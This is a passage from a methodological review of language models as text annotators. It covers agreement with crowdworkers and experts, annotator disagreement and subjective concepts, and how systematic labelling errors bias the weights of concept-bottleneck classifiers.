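A billing code records what the hospital charged for, which isn't always what the note says. A patient's bill may list high blood pressure when the note never mentions it. The model also read only a limited part of each note, at most four chunks of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it could miss a diagnosis that appeared later. Suppose the model reads 95% of notes correctly, but the code matches the note in only 85% of cases. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model matches the code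 in

0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5%

of cases, and a very good reader looks mediocre. The actual gap can't all be put down to the codes, though, since the questions and documents were different too. X-ray reports often state a finding outright.

A radiologist who wrote the questions is the best judge of whether the model answers them as intended. But we can't tell from one person's labels whether other radiologists would understand the questions the same way, or how much agreement is realistic. If the model calls a heart outline normal and the radiologist doesn't, a second radiologist might have agreed with the model. Experts do disagree with each other on hard cases. The experts on climate security and fiscal policy agreed on only 60% of the texts that most divided the models.

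Fifty reports are also too few to measure recall for rare findings. Some features did not appear in any of the 50 reports, so McInerney and colleagues had to leave them out of the AUROC results. Having a second radiologist label the same reports would show how often the two radiologists agree, but measuring recall for rare findings would still require more reports.

### ChatGPT against crowdworkers

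Expert and trained annotators were also central to an early dispute over whether language models could replace crowdworkers. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave ChatGPT and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk the same instructions for labelling tweets and news articles. Most of the texts were about content moderation, meaning social media companies' rules for removing posts. Political science students trained by the researchers provided the reference labels. ChatGPT matched these labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowdworkers did, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost.

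News reports took this to mean that ChatGPT labels text more accurately than annotators on Mechanical Turk. Turkopticon, an organization of Mechanical Turk workers, replied in *Beware the Hype* (2023), disputing that ChatGPT had replaced human annotators.

The study shows that ChatGPT's labels matched those of trained students more closely than the crowdworkers' labels did. It could not show that ChatGPT was better than the students, because their labels counted as correct by definition. On questions about whether a text was relevant, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 59% to 83%. Gilardi and colleagues calculated accuracy only on texts where both trained annotators had agreed. The annotators agreed on about 79% of texts on average, so this left out roughly a fifth, probably the hardest ones.

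Gilardi and colleagues also compared agreement within each group. Two ChatGPT runs agreed on 91% of texts at the default setting and 97% at a less random one. The trained annotators agreed with each other on 79% of texts, and the crowdworkers on 56%. As with Gemma, the ChatGPT figures measure repeatability.

Newer evidence supports ranking models above untrained crowdworkers, at least on political texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* recruited 165 crowdworkers for 14 tasks and compared them with three doctoral students in political science. Krippendorff's alpha with the students averaged 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowdworkers, and the models agreed with the students more than the crowdworkers did in 11 of the 14 tasks. Both averages are low partly because the researchers chose half of the texts for being contested. The German crowdworkers did much better,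 but they had a simpler task and an instructional video, and their labels were decided by a vote among three people.

### Specialist concepts

A model that beats crowdworkers may still fall short of a specialist. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on five datasets from finance, law and biomedicine. Each model received the experts' full guidelines and labelled 200 texts per dataset. Without special prompting, four models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 64% to 69% accuracy. All four scored 84% to 87% on one legal dataset but only 43% to 47% on the other, so a field such as law is too broad to predict how well a model will do.

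Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their average accuracy slightly. Tseng and colleagues also had groups of three models discuss their labels. Agreement rose to nearly perfect on all five datasets and accuracy improved, but the groups still missed many correct answers that one member had given at the start, partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether it was right or wrong. Near-perfect agreement among different models is therefore no better proof of correctness than near-perfect agreement among runs of one model.

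These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones can come close to specialists on some tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, models used a detailed codebook to sort reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels at alphas of 0.64 and 0.67, while the three doctoral students, who weren't specialists in the subject, averaged 0.46. The dataset dates from 2015, so the models may have seen some of its labels in training.

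Specialist concepts can also be too vague for anyone to label consistently. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) used categories from Appraisal theory, a linguistic account of how writers express evaluations. Agreement was too low for either the human or the model labels to be reliable training data. One problem was that the guidelines were unclear about whether annotators should mark implied evaluations or only explicit ones. Settling such questions may be a better use of an expert's time than labelling hundreds of texts. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), experts gave a small amount of input on cases where the models disagreed, and the models used it to revise the codebook. The revised codebook led to better labels than one experts had written by hand.

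### Crowdworkers who use language models

Comparing a model with crowdworkers makes sense only if the crowdworkers did the work themselves. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated from keystrokes and writing style that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers on a summarization task had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports an estimate of about 30% for a similar task. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut model use by about half.

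Summarizing is much more work than choosing "positive" or "negative", so these rates probably don't carry over to concept labels. The best current evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 tasks they had submitted between December 2022 and February 2026. These workers all used ChatGPT at least weekly, but they had used it for only 1% of the tasks, and the rate did not rise over time. About half of the assisted tasks involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, as concept labelling does.

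The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services and the researchers did not have those histories. It could also be lower for Prolific as a whole, where not everyone uses ChatGPT weekly. The problem seems worse on Mechanical Turk, whose workers reported using generative AI much more often than those on Prolific or Clickworker in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study in which 16% of the Mechanical Turk data seemed to come from bots, though probably from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots.

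How much copying inflates agreement is easy to estimate. Suppose a model matches 75% of honest human labels and 97% of labels that workers copied from the same model. If workers copied 1% of their labels, measured agreement is

0.99 × 75% + 0.01 × 97% = 75.2%

which is a negligible increase. If they copied 40%, it would be 83.8%.

Even with an overall rate of 1%, some datasets may be unreliable, because a few workers can account for most of the assisted tasks. In the data of Sehgal and colleagues, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those tasks. The German study had three crowdworkers per batch, so one worker who relied heavily on assistance could have supplied a third of the votes on 200 sentences. Donhauser and colleagues prohibited outside help but say they can't rule it out. Widespread copying seems unlikely, since their crowdworkers agreed with one another far less than Gemma's runs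 did. CEBaB's labels can't have come from ChatGPT, because they appeared before its release in November 2022.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers said they had noticed language-model use, often because of the writing style. Style can't reveal whether a model chose a concept label, because a label such as "negative" looks the same whether a person or a model chose it.

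*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) looks for information in crowdworkers' answers that a model's answers don't contain. The researcher has a model label the texts, then compares the workers' answers only on texts that the model gave the same label, such as 100 reviews it marked "negative" for service. Two workers who copied this model would answer "negative" every time. Their answers to the same review would match 100% of the time, but so would their answers to different reviews. The difference between the two rates is zero, so the workers have added no information to the model's labels.

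Now suppose two careful workers each mark 80 of these reviews "negative" and 20 "unknown", and match on 92. If their answers were unrelated to the individual reviews, they would match on only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. The 24-point difference shows that both workers noticed something in the reviews that the model's label did not capture. The method works best against workers who simply copy some of their answers, and is much less reliable against those who read the text first and then decide whether to use the model's answer.

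## What does agreement mean when a concept is subjective or ambiguous?

Careful annotators who follow the same instructions can label a text differently without any of them making a mistake. Researchers call this human label variation. When it occurs, a model's label may differ from the reference label but still match how many people read the text. Agreement with the reference label may mean only that the model's label matches the majority's.

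### Four sources of disagreement

Sometimes a concept's definition is incomplete. Suppose annotators must label a review's opinion of the food as positive, negative or unknown. "The steak was superb but the fish was inedible" contains two opinions, and the annotators have no instructions for combining them. A rule for mixed reviews solves this. For example, in the sample concept "build quality" that Ludan and colleagues showed GPT-4, the answer guide assigns "uncertain" to any review that mentions both good and bad aspects.

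*What are They Thinking?*, the study of ambition and envy, used a simple procedure to find such gaps. The researchers drafted a definition and had a language model write examples without seeing the draft. Each researcher then labelled the examples alone, using both the draft and intuition. When they noticed they were relying on a feature missing from the draft, they added it, and they removed features that turned out not to matter. The definitions were ready after two or three rounds.

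Other concepts are a matter of degree, and people set different thresholds. One of the political posts that Lam and colleagues used to test LLooM credits a success to "the Pennsylvania Democrats who organized, knocked doors, donated, and voted". LLooM labeled this as advocacy and the human rater did not. The post clearly supports a side but doesn't argue for a cause, so the label depends on how much support counts as advocacy. A definition with examples on either side of the threshold would help raters agree more, although some posts will always fall near it.

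A text may also lack the information needed to answer the question. "The service was the same as last time" could be praise or a complaint, and a reader who doesn't know about the last visit can't tell which. Labelers can agree if the definition includes a rule to answer "uncertain" in such cases, but they still won't know what the service was like.

Finally, readers with different backgrounds may read a text differently. In another post, a politician promises to secure resources for Head Start, a US programme that prepares young children from low-income families for school. The human rater, who knew of the programme, labelled the post as advocacy, but LLooM did not. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model, GPT-3.5, may have lacked this knowledge. If so, a note explaining Head Start would remove the difference. But if people disagree about whether a joke is insulting because they have had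 different experiences with such jokes, a definition can only establish whose reading to use for the label.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What a better definition can do |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete definition | Superb steak, inedible fish | Remove it |
| Different thresholds | Thanks to party volunteers | Reduce it |
| Missing information | Service "the same as last time" | Standardize the answer, without supplying the fact |
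| Different backgrounds | A promise of resources for Head Start | Supply knowledge, or stipulate whose reading counts |

A text can belong in more than one row. The Head Start post doesn't use the usual language of advocacy, so a reader who knows the programme well might still say no. Telling raters the missing fact and asking them again would show whether lack of knowledge was the problem.

### How much thresholds can explain

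Different thresholds can lower κ a good deal even if two raters see the texts in exactly the same way. Suppose two people rank 100 posts from least to most like advocacy and produce the same order. One says yes to the top 20 and the other to the top 40. They agree on 80 posts, chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56, and so

κ = (0.80 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.55

On the Landis and Koch scale, that is only "moderate" agreement.

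Lam and colleagues found that when LLooM applied a concept and the person did not, the disagreement seemed to come from different thresholds. When LLooM missed a concept that the person saw, the text often required more expertise or a feel for nuance. They also write that LLooM was generally more likely to apply a concept, especially in borderline cases, but their published averages for the political posts show the opposite. LLooM disagreed with the first rater on about 40 of 400 judgements. Only about two of these were posts that LLooM alone had marked, and the rest were posts it had missed.

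A stricter threshold could account for most of those misses. If the roughly 11 posts in 100 that LLooM labeled yes had all been among the 20 the person labeled yes, κ would have been 0.66, close to the published 0.63. But the figures would be the same if LLooM had misunderstood the other nine posts. The original five-point answers could show which explanation is right, because only "strongly agree" counted as a yes. An answer of "agree" on the missed posts would have been one step short of a yes, while "disagree" would mean that LLooM had read the posts differently from the person.

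### Can researchers recognize a subjective concept in advance?

Ludan and colleagues checked the concepts that GPT-4 had generated for six datasets for problems such as subjectivity. Three of the researchers rated the concepts, and by majority vote they judged about 6% to be subjective and 9% to be harder to measure than the classifier's own task. Poem Sentiment, a dataset of lines from poems, had high rates of nearly every problem they looked for.

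If 6% of concepts are subjective, a classifier with 30 concepts would have about two subjective ones. People will probably disagree about more concepts than that, because the raters were judging their own system and rated the wording of each concept instead of labelling texts with it. A clear question can still have no answer in the text, as with "Fact Checking", and readers who understand a question in the same way can still answer it differently. Having several people label 50 texts would show more about a concept than having them rate its definition.

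### Leaving out disputed texts

Researchers often remove texts that people disagree about before testing the model. *What are They Thinking?* kept a text if all four annotators agreed and at most one had marked it "borderline". It also kept a text if three of the four agreed and none of those three had marked it borderline. This left 360 of 397 texts for ambition and 471 of 500 for envy.

On these texts, the model matched 98% of the majority labels for ambition and 93% for envy. (The study's 92% figure is for two other concepts, investigation and democracy, which a single annotator labelled.) The study doesn't report accuracy on the full sets, so the filter's exact effect is unknown, but its possible size is easy to calculate.

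| Concept | Texts dropped | Accuracy on texts kept | Accuracy on all texts if the model matched half of those dropped | If it matched none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 37 of 397 | 98% | 94% | 89% |
| Envy | 29 of 500 | 93% | 91% | 88% |

When people split two to two on a text, half is a reasonable guess for the model's accuracy, because two of the four agree with whatever it answers. Under that assumption, the error rate for ambition would be 6% instead of 2%. The accuracy figures may also be slightly too high because the researchers revised the model's prompt until the model exceeded 90% accuracy on labelled examples, apparently the same ones they used to report accuracy.

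The filter suited the study, which aimed to build collections of clear examples with and without each concept. But a deployed classifier can't skip the disputed texts. A study that reports accuracy only on clear cases should also report how many texts it removed and how the model labelled them.

### Comparing distributions of labels

Instead of removing disputed texts, researchers can keep all the votes and ask whether the model's answers are divided in the same way. One simple measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

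*d* = ½ Σ |*h*ₖ − *m*ₖ|

Here *h*ₖ is the share of people who chose label *k*, and *m*ₖ is the probability the model gives that label. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. The table compares the five votes on food for CEBaB's review "The food was average, but the service was terrible" with the probabilities from two imaginary models.

| Food label | Five people | Uncertain model | Certain model |
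|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unknown | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Positive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

For the uncertain model, *d* = ½ (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.2. For the certain model, *d* = ½ (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.4. Both models match the majority label, so they have the same percent agreement, but the uncertain model is closer to the spread of human labels. Another common measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is infinite for the certain model because that model assigns zero probability to labels that some people chose.

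Five votes are too few to judge a model on a single text. If readers in general are evenly split between two labels, the shares among five of them will differ from the true shares by 19 percentage points on average. Even a model that predicted the true split exactly would therefore have an average distance of 0.19 from the votes. With 100 votes, this falls to 0.04. Averaging the distance over many texts makes the result more stable but does not remove the part caused by having few votes per text.

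The model's probabilities can be misleading too. If researchers estimated them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, a model such as Gemma-3-27B would put almost all the probability on one label, because it nearly always gives the same answer, even on texts that divide people. AltRA-Test currently uses one model label per text, and Omar and colleagues leave the comparison of whole distributions to a future version.

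### Accepting more than one label

Someone who considers two labels reasonable still has to choose one, so votes do not fully show what people think. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate if an item can have more than one correct rating. They propose asking raters to select every label they consider reasonable.

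Suppose 100 people judge whether a reply is rude. Twenty accept only "yes", 20 accept only "no", and 60 think either answer is reasonable. If they may choose only one answer, the result depends on how those 60 decide:

share answering "yes" = 20% + *f* × 60%

where *f* is the share of the 60 who choose "yes". If *f* is 0.9, the total is 74%. If it is 0.1, the total is 26%. The majority label changes although nobody's opinion of the reply has changed. With *f* at 0.9, a model that answers "no" counts as wrong, even though 80 of the 100 people find its answer reasonable.

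Guerdan and colleagues also include careless mistakes. Their model of a forced choice is

*O* = *F*(*E*θ*)

θ* is the distribution of the sets of labels that raters would accept if they worked carefully. *E* adds slips of attention, *F* describes how raters choose one label from a set, and *O* is the resulting distribution of votes. Votes alone can't reveal θ*, because different combinations of opinions, slips and choices can produce the same *O*. The calculation also assumes that all raters make slips at the same rate and choose from a given set in the same way, which may not be true of people with different backgrounds.

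These choices can affect which model a researcher selects. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of online comments from the Civil Comments dataset. The model they would have chosen using common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for indeterminacy.

Accepting several labels makes the test more lenient, so it needs its own baseline. If either answer is acceptable on 60% of texts, random guessing is right on all of those and about half of the rest, or about 80% overall. A model that scores 85% is only slightly better than chance.

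Guerdan and colleagues describe a simpler solution for yes/no concepts, which is to add a "maybe" option and instruct raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. This single label carries the same information as a set containing both answers. An "uncertain" value in a concept bottleneck could serve the same purpose, but not if annotators also use it for texts that lack the necessary information.

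### Testing each group of annotators

Pooling all annotators can hide a group that consistently reads texts differently. Omar and colleagues simulated this with a larger and a smaller group, each with its own correct label for every text. Models that followed the larger group passed AltRA-Test at high rates, but those that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if they made fewer random errors than people did.

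They then ran the test on real annotators' ratings from DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Each person rated every conversation, so the researchers could repeat the test within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators and used each model's best prompt.

| Model | All annotators pooled | Within the 13 groups |
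|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters) | Passed | Passed in all |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Passed | Failed in the Latinx group |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Passed | Failed in the Latinx group |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Passed | Failed in the Latinx group and two others |

Omar and colleagues conclude that the group tests reveal a misalignment that pooling averages out. The evidence is suggestive but not strong. All the failures were narrow, and a model tested in 13 groups has many chances to fail. Even a suitable model with a 95% chance of passing in each group would pass in all 13 only about half the time, if the results were independent. Three models did fail in the same group, but these aren't independent findings, because each model was tested against the same 22 Latinx annotators on the same conversations.

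Passing the test is also weak evidence here, because the annotators agreed little with one another. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.20 for the whole pool, which is the recommended minimum for the test, and it was below that minimum in eight of the 13 groups. The Latinx annotators had the highest alpha of any group, 0.25, so they shared a somewhat clearer standard that a model could fail to meet. New ratings from more Latinx annotators would show whether the failures with this group persist.

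Researchers can run group tests only if they know who the annotators are. Omar and colleagues point out that choosing panels with varied labels is no substitute for this information, because an unusual label could come from a minority perspective or a careless mistake.

### When a model raises agreement

Suppose two of three people label a blunt review "not rude", the third labels it "rude", and a model gives the majority's label. Replacing the dissenter's label with the model's makes the panel unanimous. Across many texts, a model that always gives the majority's answer will raise agreement in this way. This is useful if the dissenters were careless. But if they read the reviews carefully and found them rude, the new labels hide that a third of readers disagreed with the majority.

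The standard AltRA-Test accepts any increase in agreement. Omar and colleagues therefore propose a stricter version, EQ-AltRA-Test, in which agreement may neither fall nor rise by more than a margin:

|α(mixed) − α(people)| < margin

All eleven models passed the standard test on the CEBaB star ratings. Omar and colleagues tried the stricter version only in simulations, with a margin of 0.125 × (1 − α(people)). For CEBaB, where human alpha is 0.72, that margin would be 0.035. Every model raised alpha by about 0.05 or more, so all eleven would fail the stricter version.

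Such a failure means that the model can be distinguished from a person, possibly because it is more accurate. In a small sample, failure is weak evidence of a difference. In the simulations, models with the same error rate as people passed in only 7% of runs with 100 texts, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300.

A model can pass this test without reflecting real differences of opinion, because the test compares how much people and models disagree but not which texts they disagree about. For example, if a model followed the majority but made some random mistakes, its agreement could fall to the human level and it would pass, even though its mistakes were unrelated to how the minority read the texts.

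### One fixed meaning or a score that reflects disagreement

A concept bottleneck multiplies each concept score by a fixed weight, which is a good reason to give each concept one stipulated meaning. If "rude" means "contains an insult" for some texts and "sounds impatient" for others, no single weight can be right for both, and a reader can't tell what the explanation means. Anyone correcting a score also needs to know what it should measure. Omar and colleagues argue more generally that training or evaluating a model usually requires one target per item, so the judgement that annotators share is what matters.

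A stipulated definition may differ from a word's ordinary meaning. *What are They Thinking?* defines envy as resentment or discontent at another person's advantage. Someone who cheerfully says "I envy you your garden" is not envious by this definition. A model and a group of annotators using it could agree almost perfectly, but their agreement would be evidence about envy as defined, and users of the classifier might still understand "envy" more broadly.

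The alternative is to make the score reflect the disagreement. The five votes on the average food could be replaced by their mean, (−1 − 1 − 1 + 0 + 1) / 5 = −0.4, instead of the majority's −1. With the illustrative food weight of 0.92, the food would then lower the predicted rating by 0.37 stars instead of 0.92.

*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for this approach. It studied image classifiers that let people correct the concept scores and enter a probability when they were unsure. Classifiers trained only on definite labels benefited much less from uncertain corrections. Training on uncertain labels restored some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in the training labels did harm.

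These results may not carry over to disputed concepts in text. Collins and colleagues studied people who are unsure of their own answers, for example because a bird's tail is hidden in a photograph. If three people are certain that a text is rude and two are certain that it isn't, the score is also 0.6, but none of them is unsure. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticizes existing methods for treating the language model's labels as certain and proposes a way to include the model's uncertainty in training. However, a model can be very sure of a label that people disagree about, so its uncertainty can't substitute for a measure of their disagreement.

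Averaging also loses information. A food score of 0 could mean that everyone answered "unknown" or that half answered "positive" and half "negative". Separate scores for the shares of "positive" and "negative" labels would distinguish these cases but double the number of weights a reader has to understand.

When readers disagree about a concept because of their backgrounds, the two positions can be combined by making the readers part of the definition. "Rude" could mean that at least 30% of a stated group of readers would call the text rude. This meaning is fixed, and a large minority can still determine the label. Guerdan and colleagues treat such a cutoff as a policy decision, and Civil Comments uses 50% for toxicity. Checking a model against such a definition takes many more votes, because even 100 readers give a margin of error of about nine percentage points around 30%. At CEBaB's rate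 of 3.5 cents per judgement, 100 votes on each of 100 texts would cost $350 per concept.

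## What systematic errors do language models make, and how do they change the classifier?

Even when everyone agrees on what a concept means, a model can make systematic errors, which, unlike random errors, lean in a consistent direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives several examples, such as a model that scores texts higher than people do or keeps misclassifying certain topics.

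Percent agreement doesn't distinguish errors that cancel out from errors in one direction. If a model misses 50 reviews that complain about noise and wrongly marks 50 others, its total number of complaints is still correct. A model that misses 100 and wrongly marks none has the same percent agreement with people, but its total is 100 too low.

### Marking a concept on thin evidence

Some models mark a concept as present when the text only hints at it. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a language model checked computer-generated clinical text for six sensitive diagnoses. A human annotator, working blind, labelled a random sample of 300 texts. The model had marked a diagnosis as present in 51 of them, and the annotator rejected 19 of these. The model did not miss any diagnoses that the annotator found.

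Most of the mistakes occurred when the model's only evidence was symptoms. It was right in 3 of those 18 cases, compared with 29 of the 33 cases with other evidence. An annotator then reviewed all 1,270 symptom-only positives in the wider study and changed 1,008 of them (79%) to negative. The annotator knew these labels were suspect and so may have rejected too many, but the result is consistent with the blind check.

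*Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) found a similar pattern in a model that labelled biomedical passages. In a small sample of 20 passages, people had marked 37 concepts, and the model added 104 others. The researchers accepted 17% of these additions as concepts that the human labels had missed. Of the additions, 30% turned a partial cue into a broader claim, and 27% were inferences that the passage did not support. Counting the accepted additions as right, and assuming the model also found all 37 human concepts, at most 39% of its labels were right.

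A restaurant classifier with this habit might mark "noisy" because a review mentions a crowded room.

### Missing a concept that is there

Other models make the opposite error. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) compared several models with people on Bengali social media posts and found that the models often chose "No", "Neutral" or "Other" where people chose a more specific label. On average, the models missed about 37 of 46 hateful posts and 26 of 35 sarcastic ones. They also missed 46% of the posts that people had labelled as positive or negative in sentiment. A concept bottleneck's "unknown" is a similar fallback answer, so these results are evidence against a general rule that models avoid it.

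Language models can also miss a concept when the text is long. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) used a Qwen model with seven billion parameters to find remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings. Judged against the field where employers state whether a job is remote, the model wrongly labeled about 300 postings as remote and missed about 2,600 remote jobs, or 55% of them. The postings it missed were about twice as long as those it found. It usually caught "this is a remote position" near the top of a short posting, but often missed a single mention in the middle or at the end of a long one. A model could likewise miss one remark about noise in a long restaurant review.

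These studies used different models, languages and concepts, so their results can't establish that a given kind of concept always leads to the same kind of error. They do give researchers two kinds of text to check for errors: texts with related but insufficient cues, and texts that mention the concept briefly or only imply it.

### Differences between models, prompts and topics

Two models can make opposite errors on the same concept. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three open models with neutrally worded prompts.

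| Model and concept | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, offensive language | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Zephyr, hate speech | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Mistral, hate speech | 5.1% | 60.4% |

The study suggests that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant may lead some models to use an unpleasant label too rarely and others to use it too often. It could not isolate the effect of this training because the models also differed in their underlying networks and training data.

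Zephyr and Mistral are well behind the best models of 2026, but using a newer model doesn't fully solve the problem. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports widespread disagreement even among frontier models. The choice of model therefore affects which errors are likely, and it can change both the size and direction of the resulting bias in a regression.

High accuracy doesn't rule out systematic errors. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling, 2025) used four models from 2024 and five prompts to label 2,459 replies to YouTube videos. One concept was whether a reply was rational, meaning that it gave reasons in a discussion. Of the 19 combinations of model and prompt with published results, 16 had an accuracy of 84% or 85%. Yet nearly all combinations differed significantly from the human coders in how many replies they labelled rational. GPT-4o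 and Qwen2.5 labelled too few replies rational with most prompts, while a prompt based on another study's instructions raised the number.

The errors also changed a finding. With the human labels, there was no clear relationship between rational replies and whether the video was satire. Every set of model labels produced a positive relationship, and most differed from the human result by a statistically significant amount. Choosing the model with the best F1 would not have helped, because across all the concepts F1 had no significant relationship with the size of the bias, and for rationality a higher F1 went with a larger bias.

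Stolwijk and colleagues checked whether the models' errors were independent. If 20 annotators each have an accuracy of 85% and make independent errors, all 20 match the human label on only 0.85²⁰ ≈ 4% of replies. The 20 models all matched it on about 20%. On about another fifth of the replies, at least eight models disagreed with the human label, which would almost never happen with independent errors. So the models agreed with one another more than with people, and a majority vote among them would repeat many of their mistakes. Part of this pattern could come from replies that the human coders mislabelled and the models got right. Stolwijk and colleagues doubt that human mistakes explain their results, but an independent second coding of the disputed replies would test this more directly.

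Errors can also cluster in one topic and spread to a smaller classifier trained on the language model's labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), language models flagged too many TikTok comments about border control as hate speech, and classifiers trained on their labels did the same. These comments' share of the classifiers' false positives was four to five times their share of the test set, compared with 2.4 times for a classifier trained on human labels. The ratios are rough because the test set had only about 11 comments on the topic, or about 1% of the total. Leaving them out changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004, so an overall score would hardly reveal even a severe error of this kind.

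### Biases in human labels

People also make systematic errors, so a disagreement between the model and the reference label isn't always the model's mistake. In Donhauser and colleagues' study, students marked every unmentioned aspect of a restaurant as "neutral". Farahat checked LinkedIn postings that the model had marked as remote but the employer had not, and 86% of them offered remote work according to their text.

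Knowing the outcome may also bias a reader's labels. A person who judged whether job postings offered remote work was more likely to say yes for better-paid jobs, and this tendency was about three times as strong when the salary was visible. Farahat considers the difference suggestive rather than conclusive. It is still a good reason to hide star ratings from people who label concepts in restaurant reviews, because someone who sees two stars may read "the food was average" as a complaint.

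An annotator's social background can affect their judgment of how a particular group would read a text. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) describes two sources of error: whom the annotator has in mind when thinking of the group, and how the annotator turns that picture into a rating. People tend to know others like themselves, and they also judge from their own social position, so the two errors often point the same way and add up instead of cancelling. A model's errors may not be linked in this way, but the model can still fit some groups better than others, as the narrow failures with Latinx raters on DICES-350 suggest.

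### How labelling errors shrink a weight

A classifier trained on a model's labels learns its weights from groups of texts that the model has partly mixed up. Take a yes/no concept, such as whether a review complains about noise. Four rates describe the errors:

- Sensitivity is the share of texts with the concept that the model marks. It is the same as recall.
- Specificity is the share of texts without the concept that the model leaves unmarked.
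- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of marked texts that really have the concept. It is the same as precision.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unmarked texts that really don't have it.

If reviews with a complaint average μ₁ stars and the others average μ₀, the true difference is μ₁ − μ₀. The classifier, however, sees the average ratings of marked and unmarked reviews:

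marked = PPV × μ₁ + (1 − PPV) × μ₀

unmarked = (1 − NPV) × μ₁ + NPV × μ₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

estimated difference = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (μ₁ − μ₀)

The factor in front is 1 if the language model makes no mistakes and 0 if its labels are unrelated to the concept. Farahat credits the result to a 1973 paper by Aigner and writes it in terms of the wrong labels in each group, which gives the same number. The result holds exactly for a linear model with one concept, and only if the labeling errors don't depend on the outcome. For example, the complaints the language model misses must have the same average rating as those it finds. This condition failed in the LinkedIn data because the remote jobs the language model missed paid more than those it found.

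The next table applies the formula to 1,000 texts and a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Concept in 50% of texts | Concept in 5% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 450 | 45 |
| Wrongly marked | 50 | 95 |
| Missed | 50 | 5 |
| Correctly left unmarked | 450 | 855 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| PPV | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| NPV | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| PPV + NPV − 1 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

If a complaint really lowers the rating by one star, the classifier learns a weight of −0.80 for the common concept but only −0.32 for the rare one. The rare concept's weight is smaller because the language model wrongly labels some of the 950 texts without the concept as having it, and these mistakes outnumber the few texts that do have it.

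Finding all of the rare cases instead of 90% would raise the factor only from 0.32 to 0.34. Raising specificity from 90% to 99% would raise it to 0.82. A model that finds only 45% of the rare cases but has 99% specificity has a factor of 0.67, so its weight would be closer to the true value than that of the model with 90% on both. However, it would still leave more than half of the complaints out of the explanations for individual reviews.

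The errors in the hate speech results are large enough to remove most of a weight. If 10% of posts were hateful, the weight would be multiplied by about 0.20 with Zephyr's labels and 0.13 with Mistral's, even though the two models err in opposite directions.

Cohen's κ is a useful guide to how much the estimated effect shrinks. It equals the shrinkage factor when the model marks exactly as many texts as people do. In the earlier food poisoning example, the model and people each marked 20 reviews and κ was 0.49, so the estimated effect would be about half the true one, despite 98% agreement. If the model marks too many texts for a rare concept, κ is higher than the factor and understates the shrinkage. In the right-hand column of the table, κ is 0.43 and the factor is 0.32.

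Labeling more texts with the model doesn't fix its systematic errors, because it makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new texts. It only makes the wrong estimate look more certain. When Farahat drew 200 new samples from the LinkedIn data, each as large as the original, the usual 95% confidence interval missed the true value in all of them.

A shrunken weight can still be right for prediction. If the same model labels new reviews, only 32% of those it marks for the rare concept will contain a complaint, so subtracting 0.32 stars is the best prediction on average. But the weight doesn't measure the effect of a complaint. An explanation that treats it that way understates the importance of a real complaint and, when the model has marked a review by mistake, names a complaint that isn't there.

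### Errors that move weight to another concept

Errors of this kind pull a concept's weight towards zero when the classifier uses only that concept. When it uses several related concepts, the errors can also make an unimportant one look important.

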